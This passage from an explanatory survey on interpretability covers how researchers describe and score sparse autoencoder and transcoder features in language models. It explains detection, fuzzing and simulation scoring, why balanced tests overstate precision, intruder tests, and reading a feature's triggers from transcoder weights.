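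The team therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, judge how well each description matched the text that activated the feature. It gave 3 points if the feature cleanly identified the activating text, 2 if the connection was loose or concerned nearby text, 1 if it was vague or concerned text further away, and 0 if there was no connection. The researchers applied this scale to about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen for their straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure.

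The descriptions fit strong activations very well and weaker ones less well. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. The transit feature activated weakly on text such as instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

Claude 3 Opus judged only whether text that activated the feature fitted its description, so the test would do little to penalize a description that was too broad. For example, "famous structures" fits a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the feature may stay off for most famous structures.

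Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to test the other direction, how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its description. It is difficult to generate unbiased text about a concept, and a feature may represent something narrower than the researchers can tell from its examples. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tried. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on English words, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is an easy case, and the check covers only one feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) later examined the problem.

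The study's most informative tests used inputs written to separate competing descriptions of a feature. One feature activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on the misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, neither of which involves a typo. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that other features cover other kinds of error.

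They tested another feature by changing what a function does. The feature activated on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplying them. The feature also activated when "bar" called a different function that did the addition. The word "bar" is the same in all these cases, so counting the activating tokens would not have revealed the pattern.

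The team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted activations, and the features scored significantly higher on average.

### Token patterns found by a program

Asking a language model to predict every activation is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. The cost makes precision especially hard to measure, because finding a rare feature's false alarms requires a large amount of text.

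In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already developed a method for neurons that required less compute. Their program, N2G, extracts the token patterns that activate a neuron and stores them as a graph, which can be used to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

Suppose a neuron activates at 8 on the last word of "She told them, don't stop". The program first finds the shortest ending of the passage that keeps at least half of the activation. "Stop" alone gives 0, but "don't stop" gives 7, so the program discards everything before "don't". It then replaces each remaining token before "stop" with a padding token. If the activation falls sharply, that token is necessary, and if it barely changes, the pattern has a wildcard in that position. Finally, the program uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to generate replacements for the necessary tokens. "Can't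 stop" gives 6, so the program adds it to the patterns, but it leaves out "will stop", which gives 0.

This procedure changes the input and measures the result, so it can separate the tokens needed to activate a neuron from those that just appear nearby. It can also reveal polysemantic neurons. For example, one neuron's patterns formed three unconnected groups, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

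Foote and colleagues applied N2G to all 18,432 MLP neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The model was a favourable case because its activation function was designed to make neurons more monosemantic. The researchers split each neuron's top 20 passages in half, built patterns from one half and tested them on the other, counting a neuron as active when it was above half of its maximum activation. Average precision fell from 0.67 in the first layer to 0.38 in the last, and average recall fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

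Two simpler methods show how much context matters. The first predicted an activation on every token that had activated the neuron before. In the first layer, its recall was 0.89 but its precision was only 0.45. The second also required the same five preceding tokens, which raised precision to 0.97 but cut recall to 0.13. N2G did better than both because it keeps only the context that the neuron needs. All the test passages were top examples, so these figures provide little evidence about moderate and weak activations.

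Gao and colleagues adapted N2G to SAE features because they wanted to measure precision as well as recall, and GPT-4 simulations were too expensive for that. They built each feature's patterns from a random sample of up to 16 activations, rather than from its top examples, and used another 16 to measure recall. They also checked whether a pattern depended on its position in the text.

On GPT-2 small, a short list of patterns captured features most easily when the dictionary was large and only a few features were active at once. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK features as for ReLU features, while precision was only slightly lower. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. That is plausible because TopK sets many weak activations to zero, and a short list of patterns would miss scattered weak activations.

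The results varied widely between features. In one of the paper's examples, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and in another they had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Gao and colleagues note that N2G can capture only "very simple patterns", so a feature with a low score may still be meaningful. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably score low, because it activates on descriptions of the bridge in many languages, and these descriptions have few tokens in common.

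A high score can also be misleading, because if a feature is active on most tokens, almost any prediction that it is active will be right. Gao and colleagues therefore also replaced the features' real activations with the values N2G predicted, and measured how well GPT-2 small could still predict text. This test gives more weight to the activations that affect the model. N2G's patterns explained more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) later proposed another structured language for describing features.

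### Weak activations and missing proxies

All of these studies had trouble with weak activations. Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have failed to separate two features, or other active features may be interfering. The feature's description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The right response depends on the cause. Ignoring everything below a threshold would remove interference, but would discard useful information if weak activations represent low confidence.

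Templeton and colleagues were not very worried, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the strongest ones to influence the model most. The argument is strong for a one-layer transformer, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by how strongly it activated the Arabic feature, they found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. They concede that the argument is only heuristic for larger models. Gao and colleagues were more worried about GPT-4, where they found that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

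The other unsolved problem was testing features that had no simple proxy. If a feature was described as activating on text about fantasy games, a language model could judge whether the activating passages fitted that description. But measuring how often the feature stayed off when it should have been active also required a fair sample of other text about fantasy games, and in mid-2024 researchers had no cheap and reliable way to get such samples for millions of features.

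## Describing and scoring features by the million, from 2024

By mid-2024, researchers could train far more features than they could afford to describe. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, but $1,300 with its own pipeline, which used the open model Llama 3.1. Most of the saving comes from scoring, where a language model answers yes-or-no questions about short passages instead of predicting a number for every token. Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues presented the full version of the pipeline later that year in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and several later studies of SAEs and transcoders reuse it.

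### From activations to a description

Paulo and colleagues worked with SAEs for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it, put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the activation strengths after each passage. For a feature that activated on the idiom in "he was over the moon", for example, the brackets would enclose "over the moon" and the list would give a strength for each of the three words. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of the feature based on the 40 passages. They estimated that this step cost $200 per million features.

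Ten million tokens were too few for many features. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15 percent of a layer's features never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. Only 5 percent never activated when the stretches of text were 1,024 tokens long, as they had been during the SAE's training. On the Pile, which resembles the SAE's training data more closely, the share fell to 1 percent even with the shorter stretches. A feature may therefore lack a description only because the researchers looked in the wrong text. Among features that did activate, the choice of corpus made little difference to the descriptions' scores.

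A passage of 32 tokens may also leave out the reason a feature is active, since the model may have read as many as 256 tokens by that point. Suppose a feature activates on a character's name only in stories that have already revealed the character to be lying. The passage would contain the name but not the revelation, so the explainer would probably describe the feature as activating on names. Even with the right description, a scorer given equally short passages could not tell which uses of the name activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on such features. Changing the passage length had little effect on their scores, but these were medians over hundreds of features, and a small group that depends on distant text would hardly change a median.

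Some features are simple enough to test without a language model. In the first version of its pipeline, EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80 percent of their activations. It then placed each of those tokens in a string with 19 random ones. If the feature still activated, it did not depend on the surrounding text. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test.

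### Which passages the explainer reads

The 40 passages can come from any part of a feature's activation range, and the choice changes the description. One Gemma feature activates strongly on the word "buffer". Llama's description based on the top examples was of the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Its description based on a sample of all the activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, so the feature seems to respond to a string of letters as well as an idea. A scorer distinguished activating passages from others with 93 percent accuracy using the broader description and 74 percent using the narrower one.

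A wider sample can also obscure a pattern. Llama wrote a description about food and leftovers from another feature's top examples, which gave 89 percent accuracy. When it worked from a random sample instead, it wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and accuracy fell to 54 percent, close to guessing.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of more than 500 features to find out which sampling method works better overall. They tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The activating passages came equally from each decile of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. Median accuracy was 0.72 for descriptions written from the top examples and 0.74 for those written from random samples or from equal samples of each decile. Random descriptions scored 0.51.

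The medians differ only slightly, but the differences are larger when the results are split by activation level. Descriptions written from top examples best rejected passages that did not activate the feature, but their accuracy on activating passages fell steeply as the activations got weaker. Descriptions written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. Top examples therefore tend to give a description higher precision and lower recall, in the terms used for the "stop" feature.

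The test somewhat favours descriptions written from wider samples, because it draws equally from every decile and so its examples resemble the ones used to write those descriptions. The advantage would disappear if the test used only strong activations. But if the aim is to describe every token on which the feature is above zero, drawing from the whole range is the better default, because the strongest activations are a poor sample of those tokens.

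*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) later found the same imbalance between precision and recall when it applied the method to features of multilingual text. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64. The paper attributes the gap to descriptions that focus on the top examples, while the test also includes weaker ones.

Other choices had modest effects. Raising the number of passages from 10 to 40 increased median accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 passages brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and did not help. Llama 3.1 8B wrote worse descriptions than the 70B model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human did about as well as Llama 70B, so the explainer's ability no longer seemed to limit these scores for typical features. When scored by simulation, however, the human's descriptions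 had a median of 0.36 and the models' about 0.30, so yes-or-no tests may miss some differences in quality.

### Four ways to score a description

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should distinguish text that activates the feature from text that does not. They argue that because a sparse feature is zero almost everywhere, a rule that predicts its average strength when it is active, and zero otherwise, would account for most of the variation in its activations.

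In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages in random order, then marks each passage 1 if it should activate the feature and 0 if it should not. The scorer does not need to find the active token, so a description can score well by identifying the right kind of text.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the description. In the first version, EleutherAI made the incorrect cases by marking random inactive tokens in passages that did activate the feature. The scorer mostly failed to reject these cases, which worried the researchers because random tokens should be easy to rule out.

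Surprisal scoring uses a language model's own predictions. A good description of a feature should make the text that activates it easier to predict. For a passage x, the score compares two log probabilities:

value(x) = log p(x | description) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

Suppose the description is "text about banking". A passage about deposit insurance might have a log probability of −40 with this description and −46 with the default one, so its value is 6. A passage about gardening might have −50 and −49, so its value is −1. The description's score is the AUROC of these values.

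Embedding scoring ranks passages by their similarity to the description, much as a search engine ranks results for a query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each passage into vectors for this comparison, and the score is again an AUROC. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better results. The paper also introduced intervention scoring, which is based on a feature's effect on the language model's output.

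To check the scores against human judgement, the researchers had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, with at least five passages per feature. The costs below assume 100 test passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding, which uses the small model.

| Score | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
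|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether the passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage with and without the description | No estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Ranks passages by similarity to the description | $50 | 0.32 |

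The higher cost for simulation applies when the scorer has to predict one token at a time. The cheaper version needs the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which companies with closed models usually don't reveal.

Fuzzing scores matched human ratings more closely than simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less. But the human ratings are an imperfect standard because, like Claude 3 Opus's ratings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they would barely penalise a description that was too broad.

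The scores also measure different things. Across 800 features, fuzzing and simulation, which both depend on finding the right tokens, had a correlation of 0.75. Embedding and surprisal, which depend more on the general content of a passage, had a correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.15 with simulation. Detection correlated more strongly with embedding (0.71) than with simulation (0.44).

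Disagreements between scores can help show what is wrong with a description. Llama described one feature as activating on linking verbs that introduce more detail about a subject, typically in formal or descriptive writing. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised "is" as the right sort of word when it was marked. It scored 0.43 on detection, because "is" appears in so much text that the description didn't help the scorer pick out the passages that activate the feature. The description of another feature, which activates on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise a marked address, but simulation also required it to predict which parts were active.

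Scores also depend on the scorer. For the same descriptions, median detection accuracy was 0.74 with Llama 70B as the scorer and 0.70 with Llama 8B. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) raises this problem for simulation, where a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at guessing patterns rather than a good description. The survey places detection and fuzzing in the same family of tests, and the objection applies to them too.

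Yes-or-no tests don't account for how strongly a feature activates, but one recent variant does. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted documents into bins by the feature's strongest activation in each, with a separate bin for documents where it was inactive. The scorer guessed each document's bin, and the score was the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. The researchers then kept only features scoring above 0.7 in a classifier that detects AI-written text. With SAEs adapted to this kind of text, the classifier performed about as well on unfamiliar datasets as one that used every feature.

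### Why balanced tests overstate precision

Half of the passages in these tests activate the feature, but according to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data. This difference hardly affects recall, but it can make precision far higher than it would be on ordinary text.

Suppose a feature is active in 0.1 percent of passages, and its description matches 90 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest. In a balanced test with 100 passages of each kind, the description matches 90 of the activating passages and 5 of the others. That classifies 185 of the 200 passages correctly, for an accuracy of 92.5 percent. The precision is 90 out of 95, or about 95 percent.

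In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, 100 activate the feature and 99,900 do not. The description flags 90 of the activating passages, but it also flags 4,995 of the others. Its precision is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8 percent. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of passages that activate the feature. For this description to reach a precision of 50 percent, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent.

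Some researchers report F1 because accuracy can be misleading for rare features. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) give this reason in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, but they calculate F1 on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. A balanced sample largely defeats the purpose of switching to F1. In the example above, F1 is 0.92 on the balanced test and 0.03 on ordinary text.

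The formula above can correct for the base rate afterwards, but a small test cannot measure a low false-positive rate. A description that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages could plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 3 percent, because a description with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of making none. At that rate, with 90 percent recall and a base rate of 0.1 percent, its precision would be only about 3 percent. Testing on ordinary text would avoid this problem, but finding 100 activating passages would take about 100,000 passages. At the price of detection with Llama 70B, that would cost nearly $6 per feature, or nearly $6 million for a million features.

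Random passages are also too easy to reject. Similarly, the random excerpts in OpenAI's test would rarely have exposed the error in "year 2000 and 2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "stop" without activating the "don't stop" feature, a sample of 100 inactive passages has only about a 10 percent chance of including one such passage. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context.

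Quirke and colleagues give a real example from a skip transcoder whose features are either fully on or fully off. The description of one feature, that it activates on the verb "search" and its variants, got perfect scores. But in a list of book titles among the passages that activate the feature, one instance of "Search" did not activate it.

Some metrics barely penalize descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics by taking the correct labels for a concept and adding an equal number of wrong ones at random. A useful metric should give the altered labels a lower score. For a perfectly described feature that is active on 0.1 percent of inputs, the wrong labels lower precision from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

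AUROC and the "top-and-random" version of correlation also failed this extra-labels test. F1, ordinary correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both it and another test that removed half of the correct labels. The failures occurred mostly with rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10 percent of the inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. Sparse features are rare by design, so this weakness matters more for them than for most neurons. These results assume inputs in their natural proportions, so even a metric that passes does not correct for a balanced sample.

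A more practical remedy is to choose harder inactive passages. EleutherAI proposed taking them from text that activates a feature with a similar decoder vector. A description would then score well only if it distinguished, say, "don't stop" from other uses of "stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such passages per feature alongside 50 random ones. It also has two language models write descriptions and test each other's. Harder passages are better at exposing descriptions that are too broad, but because they are selected, they do not give the error rate on ordinary text.

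### Separate measures for separate failures

A single score gives little idea of what is wrong with a bad description, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures. Clarity, responsiveness and purity concern what activates the feature, and faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the output.

To measure clarity, the researchers have a language model write text that fits the description, then compare the feature's activations on this text with those on random natural text. To measure responsiveness, they have a model rate samples of natural text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly each expresses the described concept, then check whether the samples rated 2 activate the feature more strongly than those rated 0. Each measure equals |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 when activation does not distinguish the two groups and 1 when it separates them completely.

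Purity uses the same rated samples but asks whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. The researchers rank the samples by activation and calculate the average precision:

purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j

At each activation threshold j, r_j is the share of concept samples above the threshold, and p_j is the share of samples above it that express the concept.

Suppose only two of 100 samples express the concept, and they rank second and fourth by activation. Half of the top two samples express the concept, as do half of the top four, so purity is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5. Responsiveness is 0.97, because both concept samples rank above nearly all of the other 98. A polysemantic feature can therefore have high responsiveness and low purity if its description covers only one of its triggers.

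Puri and colleagues' "precision" differs from precision in tests such as detection. They treat the feature as the classifier and the description as the truth, whereas those tests use the description to predict the feature. Their precision, p_j, is the share of activations that the description covers, which is recall in detection.

Together, the measures can identify particular mistakes in a description. One feature activates on the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was "belt". The description scored low on clarity because new sentences about belts did not activate the feature, but high on responsiveness and purity because the natural samples that activated it contained the word. Another description captured its feature's main trigger but scored low on purity because the feature also activated on unrelated text.

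Descriptions with high simulation scores still had some of these problems. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10 percent with the highest simulation scores. These were only slightly better than the full set on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Puri and colleagues also reached a different conclusion from Paulo and colleagues about SAE size. Paulo and colleagues found that the median detection score in Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.70 to 0.74 as the number of features increased from 16,000 to 131,000. Puri and colleagues found that average clarity in the smaller Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.57 to 0.46 as the number of features increased from 16,000 to 65,000, and that responsiveness and purity fell slightly. They suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact description harder to write. The two results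 are compatible, though the models and methods differ. An approximate description of a narrow feature may be enough to reject random passages, but not to write new text that activates the feature.

FADE discards samples with a rating of 1, where the concept is only partly present. In a trial with GPT-4o as the rater, these outnumbered the samples that clearly expressed the concept, by 24,766 to 19,716. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating in the study, agreed with GPT-4o on only 45 percent of these partial cases. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but also removes the borderline text where descriptions are most likely to fail.

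### Tests without a description

A low score for a description may mean that the feature is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They consider a feature interpretable if someone who has seen examples of what activates it can recognise others, even if no short phrase sums up the pattern.

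The main test is intruder detection. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick the intruder, which activates other features but not the one being tested. The active tokens are marked in the other four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. If four passages have units of measurement marked, as in "2000 kg of steel", and the fifth has a marked phrase about walking a dog, the intruder is easy to identify. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The four activating passages all come from the same decile of activation strength, so the test can also measure how interpretable a feature is at each activation level.

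The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent in the highest activation deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the lowest deciles but stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it remained above 75 percent even in those deciles, so weak activations are not always noise.

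Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.84. Humans usually scored a little higher, so Claude does not seem to have relied on patterns that people cannot see. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, so the test needs a capable judge. The human scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50, which suggests that the description-based scores, especially fuzzing, reflect something about the features themselves. However, the human sample is small, and the human judges had designed the test.

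In another version, all five passages activated the feature but one came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four strong ones 51 percent of the time, but a strong passage among four weak ones only 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The first result rules out the idea that most features simply mark the presence of one concept, because strong and weak activations would then look alike and the judge could only guess. The asymmetry also does not fit the idea that strength measures the degree of some property, because the intruder should then be easier to find when the deciles are further apart, whichever of them it came from. Strong activations may share an obvious theme while weak ones are varied, so that a strong passage does not stand out among weak ones.

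Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs less compute, using a model with 22 million parameters to measure whether passages that activate the same feature have similar vectors. The test's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. Each vector represents the whole passage, and the marked tokens probably have little effect on it.

Intruder detection mainly tests whether a feature's activations have something in common, because the intruders are not chosen to resemble the other passages. It would not reveal, for example, that "don't stop" activates a feature while "will stop" does not. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly described two tests that come closer to detecting such differences.

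In the sort eval, a language model is given the strongest examples for two features and one new passage, and picks the feature that the passage is more likely to activate. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The researchers had noticed clusters of SAE features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts, and they wanted to know whether a model could tell such features apart. Similar pairs are harder to separate and make a more informative test. Separating two features for tax law would show that their examples reveal a real difference, whereas separating a tax law feature from one for Hebrew script shows little. Detection cannot provide this evidence because its score is unaffected when many features share the same description, as McCann (2026) proves in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

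The contrastive eval tests for unexplained gaps in a feature's activity. A model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge sees the top examples for a feature that is active on just one of the sentences, and predicts which one. Anthropic designed this test after finding gaps like that of a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one kind of flower but not another. If such gaps are common, the judge will often be wrong, because the top examples give no reason to expect them.

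The researchers used both tests, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, to compare six types of SAE. The newer types did better than the standard one, but the differences among them were too small to interpret. To decide which measures to trust, the team had checked whether scores improved as the SAE's training loss fell. The check is reasonable, but it assumes that a lower loss produces more interpretable features, which is part of what researchers use such tests to find out.

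## Reading a transcoder feature's triggers from the weights, from 2024

The descriptions discussed so far come from text that activates a neuron or feature, so they can cover only the triggers in that text. Dunefsky and colleagues showed how to work out what activates a transcoder feature using the transcoder's weights, which stay the same for every input after training and determine how much one feature contributes to another.

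### Why one input is not enough

Dunefsky and colleagues use an example to show that an experiment on one sentence may not reveal what activates a feature in others. Suppose researchers want to explain a feature from an SAE trained on an MLP's output. They take a sentence that activates it, switch off features in the MLP's input one at a time, and find that the one for Polish surnames was necessary. In other sentences, a feature for English surnames might activate the output feature just as well, or the Polish-surname feature might be active while the output feature is not. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general result, but it no longer shows how much the link matters in any one of them.

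The researchers therefore wanted to split each contribution into a part that depends on the input and a part that is "input-invariant", meaning the same for every input. An SAE placed after an MLP does not allow this. The usual estimate of one feature's contribution to another multiplies the earlier activation z by the rate at which the later activation z′ changes with it:

z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

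Here y is the activation of the MLP between the two features. The last factor changes from input to input, because a neuron passes on a change only when it is active. For example, an MLP might have a single neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is the activation of the Polish-surname feature and q that of another feature. When q is 1, raising p from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the neuron's output by 0.5. When q is 0, the same change has no effect, because p + q − 1 stays negative. So no single number describes the link, and a real MLP has thousands of such neurons.

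### Splitting a contribution into two parts

A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, so there are no neurons left between one feature and the next. Take a transcoder feature in a later layer, with encoder vector e and bias b. Its activation is ReLU(e · x_mid + b). The MLP's input, x_mid, is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers before that point. The dot product of e with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so an earlier MLP contributes e · MLP(x). If that MLP's transcoder is accurate, its output can replace the MLP's:

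MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

where z_j is the activation of feature j and d_j is its decoder vector. The contribution of feature j to the later feature is therefore

z_j × (d_j · e)

The activation z_j depends on the input, but the dot product d_j · e depends only on the weights. If an earlier feature has the decoder vector (0.2, 0.9) and the later one has the encoder vector (1, 2), their dot product is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2. The earlier feature then adds 0.6 to the later feature's sum when its activation is 0.3, and 1 when its activation is 0.5.

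This partly answers the questions about surnames. If a feature for English surnames also has a large positive dot product with the later feature's encoder vector, it will contribute to that feature whenever it is active. A feature with a large negative dot product could keep the later one off. But the later feature activates only if all the contributions and the bias add up to more than zero, so no single dot product is enough to determine when it activates. The formula also covers only the direct route between two features, so the researchers apply it again at each step to follow routes through the layers in between.

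### From encoder vectors to tokens

The same reasoning applies to the token embeddings. If W_E is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, then

de-embedding vector = W_Eᵀ e

has one entry per token, which gives that token's direct contribution to the feature. Sorting the entries ranks the whole vocabulary, including tokens that a corpus might hardly ever contain.

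For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally activates on Polish surnames. The list is slightly broader, since "chenko" is typical of Ukrainian names and "oglu" of Turkish ones.

In later layers, a token's embedding is only a small part of a feature's input. The researchers therefore find the first-layer features with the strongest fixed links to the later feature, then read those features' de-embeddings.

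Triggers in earlier words reach a feature through attention. An attention head's output at token t is a weighted sum over tokens s, and the contribution of token s to a later feature is

score(t, s) × (W_OVᵀ e) · x_s

The score measures how strongly the head attends from t to s, and the head's value-output matrix W_OV determines what information it copies. W_OVᵀ e works like a new encoder vector applied to the earlier token. Its de-embedding shows which words would increase the feature's activation if the head attended to them.

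Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. Earlier work had found that one attention head in layer 9 and the MLP in layer 10 were important for this behavior. They took the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts and followed their fixed links back through that head to the first layer. The first-layer features they reached had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

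### Interpreting features without reading the text

A researcher who has already seen a feature's top examples may notice only the connections that fit those examples. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran nine blind case studies on randomly selected features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They could inspect any weights and trace contributions on text that activated the feature, but they could see only each passage's index number, not its words. They looked at the top examples only after settling on a hypothesis.

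They began with a token on which one feature's activation was 11.91. Two first-layer features at the same token contributed strongly, and the de-embeddings of both were variants of a semicolon. Other contributions came through attention from features for an opening parenthesis, surnames and years such as 1973. The researchers guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in academic citations. They were right, and the passage they had traced turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

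Many of the top examples also had a comma before the year, but the researchers had found no comma feature in their tracing. When they tested the comma's effect, the activation was 12.5 for "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 for "(Leisman 1976;", so the comma hardly affects the feature. A description written from the top examples could easily have included the comma.

First-layer features often correspond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal much of the hidden text. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers chose not to look at which first-layer features were active and used only the fixed links to them.

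| Guess | What the activating text showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
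| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Local context, with varied text at weaker activations | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Sciences including chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

Seven good guesses out of nine is encouraging for a method that hides the text from the researchers, but they graded their own guesses, and one success was correctly guessing that a feature had no clear meaning. They also checked their guesses mainly against the strongest examples, and the "total estimated" guess fitted many of those but failed on weaker ones.

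The guess about "caught" was too broad, and it also left out a condition. In every top example, "caught" was a participle. "He was caught" gave an activation of 19.97, while "He caught the ball" gave 0.81. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the values became 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction between the two uses, so tracing through them could not fully explain why the original activations differed.

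### Weights that link unrelated features

Transcoder error is one of several limits on what the weights can show. Attention scores depend on the input, so the weights show what a head would copy from a word but not whether it will attend to that word. The model also rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, by an amount that varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the length of the residual stream vector before and after.

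A large weight may also have no effect on the model. Under superposition, unrelated features can have large dot products by accident, and the link between them makes no difference if they are never active together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found many such links in an 18-layer model. Many of the features most strongly linked to a feature that promotes the names of games had no obvious connection with games. In a larger sample, even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

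Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each weight V by a measure of how active the earlier feature s is when the later feature t is active:

adjusted weight = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

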